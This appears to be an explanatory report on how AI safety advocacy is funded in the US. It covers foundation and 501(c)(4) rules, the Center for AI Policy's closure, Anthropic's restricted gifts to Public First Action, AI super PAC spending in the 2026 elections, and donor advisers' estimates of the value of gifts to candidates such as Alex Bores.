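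The largest funder in the field is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its staff recommend grants, and several separate bodies pay out the money. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists these bodies as the couple's Good Ventures Foundation, donor-advised funds, a public charity and the Coefficient Giving Action Fund, which is a 501(c)(4) organisation.

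Coefficient can therefore fund lobbying if its donors put money into the Action Fund. Other rich families could do the same. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *To Save American Democracy, Donors Should Trade Tax Breaks for Political Wins* points out that a family foundation whose donors are still alive can set up a 501(c)(4) organisation with their new gifts, as the Heising-Simons Foundation did. Only money already in a foundation has to stay under its rules.

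Housing has been one of the Action Fund's main interests. It gave $2,977,361 to California YIMBY and $1,966,904 to Open New York, which both campaign for more homebuilding, according to Kindora's grant-data profile, *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*. Grantable's profile of the same name lists the fund's assets in 2024 as $41.2 million and its giving that year as $16.8 million.

The known AI grant to a 501(c)(4) organisation went to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a bipartisan group that lobbies Congress. Open Philanthropy's *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support* records $3 million over two years, which *Stop donating to AI safety research* dates to August 2024. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Responsible Innovation General Support* records another $3 million over two years for ARI's sister charity, which does policy research and education. If the funder spread the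 ARI grant evenly, it came to $1.5 million a year, about 9 per cent of what the Action Fund gave away in 2024. The forum post found no other large AI grant to a 501(c)(4) organisation. When a reader listed several more policy groups that Coefficient had funded in 2025, the post's author replied that they all seemed to be charities and asked to hear of any major 501(c)(4) grants.

Moskovitz and Tuna have also spent their own money on elections. *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*, a profile by the critical watchdog InfluenceWatch, lists 2018 gifts from Moskovitz of $3 million to MoveOn.org Political Action and $2 million to Senate Majority PAC, both Democratic-aligned groups. Tuna gave $1.2 million to Real Justice PAC the same year. Neither the law nor a general dislike of politics explains why the funder they back has supported so little AI lobbying.

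Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says that some excellent opportunities fall outside what Good Ventures wants to fund, such as certain conservative groups working on AI policy. It also argues that the source of money matters more in policy than in, say, delivering medicine. A right-of-centre group benefits from recognisably right-of-centre funders, and a group working on European policy benefits from European ones. Many grantees also don't want a single funder to supply most of their budget. If a group wants at most half of its money from Good Ventures, each new dollar from another funder lets it accept one more from Good Ventures.

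Partly for these reasons, Coefficient says it can usually offer outside donors AI safety opportunities that are 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' own marginal grants. That estimate covers all of AI safety, so it does not show that lobbying in particular is more cost-effective.

The essay does not discuss 501(c)(4) organisations or elections. Advocates say that Coefficient fears for its reputation. *Stop donating to AI safety research* argues that Coefficient is wary of politically charged work, especially work that opposes particular companies, and suggests that ARI got its grant because ARI is bipartisan. Coefficient's published concern is instead about harm to the group that takes the money. The two concerns overlap, though. If a Republican lobbyist's largest funder has given millions to Democratic committees, the lobbyist has a problem whether or not the funder worries about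 its own reputation.

### The other funders, and the ban on foreign money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which calls itself a "virtual fund", collects and evaluates applications, and donors then decide which to fund. It expects to distribute between $20 million and $40 million in 2026. Its main donor is Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype. The *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* names him as the funder of that round. SFF keeps a donor-advised fund at a community foundation, but its grants do not all have to come from there. In one round, SFF recommended $1,621,000 in general support for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a 501(c)(4) organisation that lobbies Congress.

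The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of AI, has its own 501(c)(4) organisation and received a very large gift from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?* (Eevee, 2025), a forum post that collects notes on possible recipients, records that the institute also made a fairly large grant to the advocacy group Encode, and that SFF made a smaller one. The institute has therefore paid for advocacy by its own staff and by other groups.

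Manifund, a website through which donors fund individual projects, can legally fund lobbying as long as it is an insubstantial part of its grants. But it first offered one campaigner for a pause in AI development a standard contract that covered only charitable activities. Like the foundations' grant letters, this contract was stricter than the law. Manifund later wrote her a different one that allowed for her advocacy.

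Longview Philanthropy mainly gives advice. According to its *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future*, it offers tailored recommendations to people who give over $1 million a year, who can either give directly to the recommended groups or contribute to one of Longview's funds. A client who gives directly can support a lobbying organisation. One adviser on political gifts who endorses Longview's Frontier AI Fund expects that fund to support charities.

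Nationality also limits some of the richest donors. Tallinn is Estonian, and Buterin was born in Russia and grew up in Canada. Unless they have green cards, the ban on foreign election money applies to them. This helps explain why election money is scarce, but not why lobbying money is, since a foreign donor can still pay for lobbying.

That option may narrow. The House Ways and Means Committee (2023) asked the public whether Congress should act on foreign money that reaches elections through charities and 501(c)(4) organisations. An organisation that both lobbies and campaigns already has to keep foreign gifts out of its election spending, so a group that only lobbies can more easily accept money from a large foreign donor.

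### Anthropic shares

The wealth of Anthropic's founders and employees could exceed all of these pools. In February 2026 the company raised money at a valuation of $380 billion. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that all seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Forbes estimated that each co-founder held about 1.8 per cent of the company. On those figures, each promise is worth roughly $5.4 billion and all seven are worth $37.8 billion, nearly ten times what Coefficient has ever given away.

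How much of this money could fund politics depends on whether the owner has already handed over her shares. Once an employee commits shares to charity under the company's match, neither those shares nor the company's matching shares can support a candidate. If the shares go into a donor-advised fund, the fund's sponsor owns them. The employee can still recommend which charities benefit, but she can't take the shares back, even if a bill or an election later seems more urgent. The match is optional, but it rewards employees for making this permanent commitment early. At least one employee has had second thoughts about such a commitment.

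The founders' promises are looser, because the shares remain a founder's personal property until transferred and can legally be given to a 501(c)(4) organisation as well as to a charity. Each founder's unpledged fifth would be worth about $1.35 billion on the same figures, and the rules for foundations and donor-advised funds do not apply to that money.

However, shares in a private company are hard to turn into cash. In February 2026 Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of their shares, which gave some of them cash before that year's elections. In March 2026 Transformer expected the company to go public within the following year. Insiders usually have to wait months after a listing to sell, so money that depends on the listing was unlikely to arrive in time for the November 2026 midterms. The first national elections it can influence will probably be those of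 2028.

### Reasons that have nothing to do with the law

Charities that campaign about AI can receive money from foundations and donor-advised funds, but they may still struggle to raise it. A commenter on *Stop donating to AI safety research* listed several, including PauseAI US and Palisade, and wrote that nearly all of them were funding-constrained too, because most large funders, with exceptions such as SFF, dislike advocacy of any kind. The post's author agreed that the difference between research and advocacy matters more than tax status, but still thought that the shortage was worst among 501(c)(4) organisations. The commenter gave no budgets to support his claim, but if he is right, the law is not the main obstacle, and changing the tax rules would help less than persuading funders to support advocacy.

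Grantmakers may find research easier to judge than lobbying. Coefficient can cite concrete results from its AI grants, such as tests of hacking ability that developers run before releasing a model, or more than 4,500 people enrolled in courses. Lobbyists work largely in private meetings, and the fate of a bill doesn't show how well they did. Dozens of people can claim credit for a bill that passes, and a lobbyist may still have done well on one that fails. The same commenter called lobbying "opaque" and preferred the campaign group ControlAI partly because it writes so much about what it does.

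But the Action Fund's housing grants are evidence that this is not the full explanation. Coefficient gave one housing group almost as much as it gave ARI, and lobbying for homebuilding also takes place in private meetings. Housing results may be easier to measure, though, since a funder can eventually count building permits but can't count the AI disasters that a law prevented.

Political failures are also more visible than failed research. A paper that leads nowhere attracts little attention, but a losing candidate's donors appear in public records, and opponents can use their names. For a funder that also supports global health and animal welfare, a partisan fight over AI could damage that unrelated work. None of the funders has published an estimate of how large the damage might be.

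Another explanation is limited expertise. The field's grantmaking teams are small, and Longview entered 2026 with six people working on AI grants. Coefficient admits that it was slow to expand its funding of technical safety research, which it has worked on for about a decade, so it may be even slower in politics. One reader of the forum post suggested that the movement lacks excellent policy people and undervalues the humanities. Another reader, with five or six years of experience in advocacy and lobbying, had found only one or two suitable AI safety jobs in the previous six to twelve months. That is a single case from Britain, but it fits a shortage of money better than a shortage of people.

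Advocates answer that funders set the bar too high. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, Tristan Williams's post about the Center for AI Policy (a lobbying group that has since closed), argues that research does not turn into law by itself. A legislator uses up scarce political capital when she opposes rich and popular AI companies. Someone has to build a relationship with her, explain the risk and bring her a bill she can introduce. A group that can't pay staff can't do this, so it never builds the record that a cautious grantmaker wants. The argument has merit, but it applies to weak lobbying groups as much as to strong ones, so it supports small trial grants better than large ones.

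Some critics suspect a conflict of interest. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, reports that Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of serving Anthropic's interests by refusing to fund her group. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient (then called Open Philanthropy), now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. But a funder who sincerely shared Karnofsky's views on strategy would turn down PauseAI US even without any tie to Anthropic. He has argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down, while PauseAI wants to stop them from building more powerful systems.

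Campaigns also might not always benefit if Coefficient were bolder about politics. In 2026 a supporter of Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York who had written an AI safety law, proposed that Coefficient's 501(c)(4) arm give his campaign $1 million. Another commenter pointed out that this would be illegal, though the arm could give to a super PAC. The supporter then became less sure of the idea because Coefficient's involvement might also turn populist critics of the AI industry against Bores.

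## How large is the shortage, and did the money of 2026 end it?

In 2025 the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a 501(c)(4) organisation that lobbied Congress for strict AI safety laws, ran out of money and closed. It had needed $1.6 million a year. By the end of June 2026, another 501(c)(4) organisation that campaigns for AI safeguards said it had raised more than $80 million. Political money had become easier to find, but most of the new money came with conditions, was held by one organisation, or came from undisclosed donors.

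### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

CAIP began in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics, and reached its full staff of ten only in January 2025. Its main demand was a law requiring the developers of the most advanced AI systems to undergo independent safety audits. A small government office would check the audits and could block a system's release if its audit was inadequate. The staff drafted this bill and held 406 meetings with congressional offices. Three offices accepted their edits to other draft bills, though none of those bills passed. CAIP was also the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, a bill to spend $5 million on ways for laboratories that sell synthetic DNA to check who their customers are.

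In May 2025 CAIP's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, publicly asked for donations. CAIP had about $150,000 left and was spending $133,000 a month, mostly on salaries, so it could last until the end of that month. He said it could not sensibly shrink, because its two lobbyists already covered all 535 members of Congress and needed colleagues to write policy, organise supporters and deal with the press. He had asked eight funders and individual donors for money, including Open Philanthropy, Longview and the Long-Term Future Fund, without success.

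A year earlier, several donors had written six-figure cheques after a half-hour call, and Green-Lowe had found it much harder to hire people than to raise the money for their salaries. CAIP's income then fell by more than half. The difference was its reputation among funders, not its legal form, since it was a 501(c)(4) organisation in both years. Its legal form did make the crisis harder to solve, though. About 40 per cent of its work would have qualified as charitable, and one donor had pledged money to a sister charity that would take over that work, but the IRS had not yet approved the charity.

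The funders gave Green-Lowe no specific criticisms. Some told him they had better opportunities or that politics no longer seemed an effective way to make AI safer, and some had heard from third parties that CAIP was not worth funding. Tristan Williams, who worked on CAIP's policy team, at first assumed funders were against advocacy in general. He partly changed his mind after several people who knew the funders blamed CAIP itself. Their main complaint was that it had hired too quickly, which left it with people in unsuitable jobs and too little technical expertise. Williams adds that the staff disagreed about strategy and that two founding members left early.

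He had a clear incentive to blame the funders, so this is fairly strong evidence that CAIP's own mistakes mattered. He still holds funders partly responsible. By his count, the major funders employ about four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts, and he suspects they fund the kind of work they know.

Outsiders disagreed about whether to rescue CAIP. Someone who had worked with it called the team highly competent, and one donor gave $10,000 after sleeping on the decision. A sceptic warned of adverse selection, arguing that if all the well-informed funders have turned a group down, a small donor who steps in has probably missed something, and that funders rarely publish their reasons. Another reader would give only if enough others did, because a lobbyist's relationships in Washington lose most of their value if the group soon shuts down. A lobbying group can therefore fail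 even when many donors would like to save it, if each waits for the others to give.

CAIP's yearly budget was about 4 per cent of what Coefficient Giving granted that year to MATS, a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers. The field's funders could easily have afforded to keep CAIP open, so its closure is better evidence of what they thought of lobbying, and of CAIP in particular, than of how much money they had.

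### The gap in 2025

The forum post that urges donors to switch from research to lobbying illustrates the gap with figures like these:

| Organisation | Amount | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | Nearly $40 million | Money from Coefficient Giving, 2025 |
| Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems | $36.6 million | A grant from Coefficient Giving, 2025 |
| FAR.AI | Over $30 million | Money from several funders, 2025 |
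| BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety | $25.6 million | A grant from Coefficient Giving, 2025 |
| CAIS Action Fund | $310,000 | Spending on lobbying, 2025 |
| OpenAI | $2.99 million | Spending on lobbying, 2025 |
| Eleven big technology companies | Over $105 million | Spending on federal lobbying, 2025 |

The comparison with research is misleading because it sets the whole income of four charities beside one item of the Action Fund's spending. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.6 million for the Action Fund in one round, five times what the Action Fund spent on lobbying in 2025. Green-Lowe explains that published lobbying figures cover only the lobbyists' pay. He estimates that the real cost, including policy experts, support staff and publicity, is at least three to ten times higher. By that estimate, the Action Fund's $310,000 of lobbying implies a total cost of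 $0.9 million to $3.1 million.

The research figures may also cover more than one year of work, as Open Philanthropy's $3 million grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) did. But even if each of the four charities spreads its money over two years, the smallest still has about four times the upper estimate for the Action Fund. The gap is therefore still large, though far smaller than in the raw figures.

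It is also unclear whether the Action Fund is the biggest AI safety 501(c)(4) organisation, as the post claims. Williams said ARI had the largest team working on the issue, and Open Philanthropy's grant alone gave ARI $1.5 million a year. The $310,000 figure covers the lobbying of only one group in the movement.

The comparison with industry depends heavily on which companies one counts. The eleven technology companies outspent the Action Fund by about 340 to 1, but companies of that size also lobby on antitrust, privacy, taxes and much else. OpenAI, whose business is AI, outspent it by about 10 to 1. The post also cites almost $92 million that lobbying firms earned from AI issues in the first nine months of 2025. That figure presumably includes the full value of contracts that cover AI along with other subjects, because federal lobbying reports give one total for each client and a list of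 issues, without dividing the money between them.

OpenAI's lobbying spending rose more than elevenfold from $260,000 in 2023, and the chipmaker Nvidia spent $4.95 million in 2025, seven times as much as the year before. Whatever the exact ratio was, both companies were increasing their lobbying quickly just as CAIP closed.

The post also undercounted grants for policy work. It counted only three among the 158 grants that Coefficient listed for 2025, based on a search for the word "policy". A reader added five more, each worth over $1 million, which all appear to have gone to charities, such as the research centre GovAI. Coefficient therefore spent more on policy than the post suggested, but the correction doesn't show that it spent more on lobbying.

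Williams tried to estimate the total for the whole field and found that less than 2 per cent of publicly listed AI safety grants went to direct advocacy, mostly by 501(c)(4) organisations. Since some funders do not list political grants and individuals do not list theirs, he put the true share at between 1 and 15 per cent. Someone who knew the funding well suggested 2.5 per cent. If total AI safety spending is perhaps $800 million a year, an informed guess for advocacy would be $20 million. The four charities in the table received more than six times as much. But Williams thought total spending could be anywhere from $400 million to $2 billion, so his ranges put advocacy spending between $4 million and $300 million.

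Michael Dickens, the commenter who argued that campaigning charities were short of money too, doubted that legal form was driving the shortage. CAIP's loss of income supports his view, because its legal form had not changed. Dickens did not know whether money for advocacy would still be scarce a year later.

### Anthropic's $40 million and its condition

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First in late 2025 to counter Leading the Future, a super PAC network that campaigns for light regulation and a single national AI law in place of state laws. Its main backers are the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife Anna. Public First planned to spend between $50 million and $100 million on the 2026 elections, according to danieleth's *Public First changes the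 AI Super PAC Landscape*. Its central organisation is Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) with three super PACs attached. Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and the third, also called Public First, is bipartisan.

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Both gifts are for public education and policy work, and Anthropic says the group may not use either gift to help or defeat candidates at any level of government.

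For some time, almost no outsiders knew about this condition. Major newspapers and Transformer assumed the first gift would pay for election advertising. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* recounts that Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after the outlet asked whether the gift complied with the law that bars government contractors from making political contributions. The article argues that the misunderstanding probably helped Public First, because politicians may have felt safer supporting AI regulation when they believed a rich ally would defend them at election time.

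The money can still pay for a lot. For example, Public First Action ran an advertisement saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking viewers to phone him and urge him to stand firm on AI safeguards. Such an advertisement praises a politician by name, but it does not necessarily count as election work under tax law, because it does not tell anyone how to vote.

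Anthropic's gifts can also increase the amount that Public First Action can legally spend on elections, despite the condition on how the gifts themselves are used. On the usual reading of the tax rules, the organisation must keep elections below half of its spending. If it received $40 million from other donors and nothing from Anthropic, it could spend just under $20 million on elections. If it also received $40 million from Anthropic and spent that on education and lobbying, it could spend nearly all of the other donors' $40 million on elections.

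### What other donors gave

On 30 June 2026 Public First Action announced that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days. According to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), Anthropic had by then given only its first $20 million, so other donors would have supplied at least $60 million. Anthropic's second gift would take the total past $100 million.

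Public First Action keeps its donors' names private, but its super PACs must report what they receive from it. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* calculates that Public First Action had given them at least $5.5 million by the end of March. Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page in writer Molly White's campaign finance tracker, lists another $3 million in April. Jobs and Democracy received nearly $10 million more in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

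That makes about $18 million by the end of June, none of which could come from Anthropic under the terms of its gift. With the company's first $20 million, public records and statements account for about $38 million of the $80 million. The only source for the other $42 million is the organisation itself. Carson told the New York Times early in the year that the group had raised nearly $50 million, but a spokesperson did not answer when Transformer asked whether he meant the 501(c)(4) organisation or the super PACs.

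Leading the Future's announcements are also hard to reconcile with its filings. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, and Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that in April it claimed over $140 million for itself and its affiliates. Around the same time, the network had disclosed only $50 million in donations. In June, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) gave its total as more than $75 million, while Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* gave over $100 million. Some of the announced money may have been pledges to be paid later, or gifts to an affiliated 501(c)(4) organisation, Build American AI, which does not disclose its donors. Public First Action's $80 million could include pledges too.

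The two networks' spending is better documented than their fundraising. By the end of June, Leading the Future had spent more than $24 million on congressional primaries and Public First $20 million, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). A year after CAIP failed to raise $1.6 million, donors who wanted stronger AI laws were spending nearly as much on these races as the industry's largest political network.

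However, their money was much more concentrated. Most of Public First's spending went to one candidate, Alex Bores, who lost his primary in New York. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, $21.3 million of it supporting or opposing Bores.

At the end of June, Leading the Future's main committee still had $31.5 million, and Public First's three super PACs had about $2.1 million combined. Axios judged that groups focused on AI safety were "far behind" the industry in fundraising. But the super PACs' balances are a poor guide to what Public First could spend, because Public First Action can hold money and send it when it is needed for a race. Public First Action had just announced $20 million in new donations, and it does not have to publish a running balance.

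*Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports, using White's tracker, that AI super PACs on both sides spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the whole election cycle. That figure excludes the cryptocurrency industry, which some totals include. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives a total of $250 million for the two industries' super PACs.

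Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and had just over $20 million left afterwards, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Including the primaries, it spent at least $34 million. All other AI super PACs, including those campaigning for data centres as well as those campaigning for safety, therefore spent at most $45 million on congressional races.

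Trackers count spending differently. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) put direct spending by all pro-industry groups at just over $29 million in late October, which is less than the other figures imply for Leading the Future alone. But by any of these counts, neither side outspent the other on congressional races by anything like the ratios people quote for lobbying.

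### Which kinds of money are still short

An organisation is funding-constrained if it has good uses for more money than it can raise. Comparing its budget with an opponent's does not prove whether it has enough. The answer also differs a great deal between lobbying money, election money and hard money.

Money for lobbying has grown the most. Anthropic's two gifts would have funded CAIP for 25 years, or the CAIS Action Fund's lobbying at its 2025 level for 129 years. Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* that in July 2026 Public First Action could afford a $15 million project just to win support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives.

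However, one organisation holds this money, and nothing obliges it to share. In 2025 the CAIS Action Fund, Encode, PauseAI US, the Secure AI Project (which works on state laws) and the AI Policy Network (which lobbies Congress) were all seeking donations. The Future of Life Institute's lobbying arm, which could draw on Vitalik Buterin's very large gift, did not seem to be seeking any. These appeals came before the new money, so they are weak evidence of what the smaller groups need now. In 2026 ControlAI was raising money but accepting only gifts of $100,000 or more. Even if this minimum was only meant to save paperwork, it suggests that ControlAI was not close to running out of money, because a group in that position would be unlikely to refuse $50,000.

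Lobbying money, then, is probably no longer scarce overall, though small groups probably still struggle to raise it. Unrestricted money is harder to find than one would expect from the totals. A 501(c)(4) organisation can use an unrestricted gift to lobby in the spring and back a candidate in the autumn, but Anthropic's $40 million cannot be used so freely.

The case that election money is still short is weak for the 2026 congressional races. Leading the Future and its affiliates had $34 million on hand on 26 October, eight days before the election, and left much of it unspent. Sledge calculates that only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races, and campaign finance observers told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. A safety donor who gave in October to match the industry would have been matching money the industry had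 decided not to use.

The $79 million covers only congressional races. The forum post reports that Meta was also putting $65 million into super PACs for state candidates who favour the AI industry, which is more than three times what Public First had spent by the end of June. Leading the Future still has $20 million available for the next elections. So safety donors roughly kept up with the industry, but only in congressional races and only in one year.

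The amount of hard money remains small. By the end of March 2026, Anthropic employees had made 302 campaign gifts worth more than $880,000 in total, according to Transformer. They gave more than $12,500 each on average, so the money came from about 70 people at most, and the three largest donors gave about a third of it. OpenAI employees had made 162 gifts worth more than $300,000. These figures stop well before the general election and omit people who gave a campaign less than $200 in total, so the final totals will be higher.

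Anthropic also set up an ordinary PAC, AnthroPAC, in April. By late May it had raised $119,019 from employees but had not yet chosen any candidates to support. Giving all of this to campaigns would add only about 14 per cent to what employees had already given directly.

More wealth will do little to relieve this shortage because the law caps each gift to a candidate. Anthropic employees gave Bores $186,000, which took at least 27 donors at the legal maximum of $7,000. To raise $1 million for one candidate, a campaign needs at least 143 citizens or green card holders who can each afford the maximum. An employee whose shares become worth ten times as much can support more candidates but can't give any one of them more than the maximum. Willing donors are the scarce resource, and the groups trying to recruit them need far less money than a super PAC does.

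Money independent of AI companies is the hardest to measure. Anthropic supplied at most 40 per cent of what Public First Action says it has raised, so other donors matter more than news coverage suggests. But many of those donors may also work in the industry. Carson told CNBC that they include employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X.

Much of the super PACs' money from named donors also came from the AI industry. Anthropic employees had given $3.15 million by late June, including $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and $999,900 from Peter Lofgren, a member of the technical staff. The largest named gift from outside the industry was $500,000 from Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted both Anthropic's money and that of OpenAI's president in its total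 of more than $180 million given by AI companies and their leading figures to super PACs and 501(c)(4) organisations.

Guardrails Alliance, a newer super PAC, shows how little money a group can have without wealthy AI donors. Democratic organisers founded it, and tech workers back it. It campaigns for AI safety rules and workers' rights, and against attempts by AI billionaires to buy elections. At the end of June it had nearly $400,000, about 1 per cent of what Leading the Future's main committee held.

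Dependence on Anthropic matters partly because the company and the lobbying groups do not always want the same laws. Their positions have moved closer together. When Anthropic announced its second gift, it said that governments should ultimately have a way to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe, which is close to what CAIP had asked Congress for. But Green-Lowe recalled that Anthropic had mostly opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. A group that relied on Anthropic for its budget would have found it awkward to campaign for that bill. Groups that want to halt the company's work, such as PauseAI US, have to find their money elsewhere.

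## Why do donor advisers think political gifts do more good per dollar?

A few people, including Eric Neyman and Zach Stein-Perlman, research political gifts for donors who worry about AI. The blogger Jeff Kaufman (jefftk) writes in *Coming Around To Political Donations* (2026) that in autumn 2025 Neyman was assembling a group to rank such gifts by how much they would improve the long-term future. Neyman and Stein-Perlman both concluded that a handful of gifts to candidates did several times as much good per dollar as the alternatives they considered.

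### The argument and who makes it

The general case for political giving has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Large funders already pay for most of the good safety research.
2. They cannot or will not pay for politics on the same scale.
3. Individual citizens and green card holders can.
4. Government decisions strongly affect how dangerous AI becomes.
5. An individual's next dollar therefore does more good in politics than in research, by more than the break-even multiple (1.54 for a top earner giving cash).

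Neyman is the bluntest about research, writing that "the billionaires have it covered". Zvi Mowshowitz, who evaluates non-profits for donors, is more cautious. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025), he suggests that the opportunities everyone can recognise as good are probably getting funded, and that individuals should look for funding gaps that they can explain. Eevee argues that, other things being equal, an individual's gift is worth more at a 501(c)(4) organisation than at a charity, because foundations can do so little for 501(c)(4)s.

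Kaufman extends this to candidates. Foundations and donor-advised funds can't support them, and a billionaire can give a candidate no more than Kaufman can, so he concludes that his own money is unusually well suited to supporting them. His point also addresses the worry donors had about adverse selection with the Center for AI Policy, since a campaign can be short of hard money even if every well-informed funder admires it.

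Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten calculates in *Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds* (2025) that a thousand people giving $7,000 each would produce $7 million of hard money, which he considers about as much as anyone can raise for any cause. He thinks this is feasible because the effective altruism movement has thousands of well-off members who have committed a tenth of their income to good causes. He says even a politician who is certain to win wants hard money, because she can pass it to colleagues or her party and benefit from their goodwill when she later seeks a leadership post.

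A donor deciding whether to give $3,500 needs to know what her own gift would add, even if her side's hard money can't match the super PACs' total influence. A reader of Transformer's article on hard money applied a stricter test and was unconvinced. AI company employees had given $880,000 to campaigns while super PACs had spent $25 million on AI-related races, so the reader argued that hard money would need to be roughly 20 times as efficient to have equal influence. On those figures, the ratio is closer to 28. Neyman assumes a much smaller difference in efficiency, with a super PAC dollar doing about a quarter as much as an early dollar to the campaign.

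None of this shows that political gifts do more good. A cause can be short of money because money achieves little there, and the legal barriers would hold back large funders whether or not campaign gifts were useful. The rules on who may give show only that an individual's dollar is unlikely to replace money someone else would have given. An adviser still has to estimate how much a dollar changes an election and how much the election changes the danger from AI.

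### Stein-Perlman's fivefold estimate

Stein-Perlman researches donation opportunities and previously worked on AI Lab Watch, a website about AI companies' safety practices. In October 2025, replying to Eevee's forum post, he said he was happy to recommend further gifts to the AI Policy Network and the Secure AI Project, but that some gifts to politicians and PACs seemed about five times as effective as gifts to the best 501(c)(4) organisations. He invited anyone who could give at least $20,000 to message him. He did not name the recipients or publish a calculation.

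He compares gifts to candidates with gifts to lobbying organisations, which leaves open how either compares with gifts to research. If a candidate does five times as much good per dollar as the best lobbying organisation, then after tax a top earner giving cash should prefer the candidate to a research charity as long as the lobbying organisation does at least 31 per cent as much good per dollar as the charity. For someone giving zero-basis shares to a super PAC, the threshold is 49 per cent. For an employee whose charitable gifts are matched 3:1, even a cash political gift must do 6.15 times as much good per dollar as a charitable one. She should therefore prefer the candidate only if the lobbying organisation does at least 23 per cent more good per dollar than the charity.

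A fivefold advantage would therefore be enough to persuade many donors to make political gifts, but they would have to take the figure on trust. The figure also describes the best options that one adviser knew of in October 2025, before Anthropic's gifts and most of the other new political money arrived.

### What a dollar did for Alex Bores's chances

Neyman did publish his reasoning for one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a New York state legislator with a master's degree in computer science, had sponsored the RAISE Act, a bill requiring developers of the largest AI models to follow a safety plan and report serious incidents. On 20 October 2025 he announced he was running for an open seat in the House of Representatives. The Manhattan district is so Democratic that the party's primary in June 2026 would decide the winner. Neyman gave Bores a 20 per cent chance of winning.

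An extra vote changes the result only if Bores would otherwise lose by very little, so Neyman began by estimating the chance of a narrow loss. In his simplest version, he assumed that the winner's margin was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30 points, which gives a 1 in 30 chance of a margin below one point. He then assumed a two-thirds chance that Bores would be one of the top two candidates and an even chance that he would be the loser of the two, which makes the chance of him losing by less than a point 1 in 90.

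For a better estimate, Neyman guessed that Micah Lasher, the favourite, would get 35 per cent of the vote, Bores 25, Erik Bottcher 15 and the other candidates together 25. He then drew many results around those guesses from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to model shares that must add up to 100 per cent. Bores lost by less than one point in 1.45 per cent of these results. With about 90,000 voters, 1,000 votes is slightly more than one point, so Neyman put the chance of Bores losing by fewer than 1,000 votes at 1.6 per cent.

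Next he estimated that the campaign could win one more vote for every $300 it spent on advertising. An extra $300,000 would then bring in 1,000 votes and have a 1.6 per cent chance of changing the result, so each percentage point would cost about $190,000.

Money given on the first day was worth more, he argued, because campaigns announce how much they raised and a large total attracts endorsements. Bottcher had set a record for the state by raising $683,000 on his first day. Neyman multiplied the value of launch-day gifts by 2.5, which cut the cost to $75,000 per point. (For later gifts in 2025 he used a multiplier of 2.)

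Finally, he allowed for the chance that a well-funded Bores would provoke Leading the Future into spending more against him. If Bores raised an extra $1 million on launch day, the network might spend about $300,000 more in the 80 per cent of cases where it would have opposed him anyway. It would also be 5 percentage points likelier to enter the race at all, at a cost of about $2 million. Counting each super PAC dollar as a quarter of a campaign dollar, this cancels about 8.5 per cent of the benefit, which Neyman rounded up to 10. The whole calculation is

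cost per percentage point = ($300 × 1,000 ÷ 1.6) ÷ 2.5 ÷ 0.9 ≈ $83,000

which he rounded to $85,000. For gifts made later in 2025 the figure was $105,000.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout | 90,000 | Past primaries in the district |
| Chance of losing by under 1,000 votes | 1.6% | A statistical model, but with guessed vote shares |
| Cost of one more vote | $300 | Neyman's judgement and experts' casual figures, tripled for an expensive, well-funded race |
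| Launch-day bonus | 2.5 times | Political operatives' estimates, mostly 2 to 4 times |
| Loss to provoked opposition | 10% | Judgement, partly based on what a crypto super PAC spent in 2024 |

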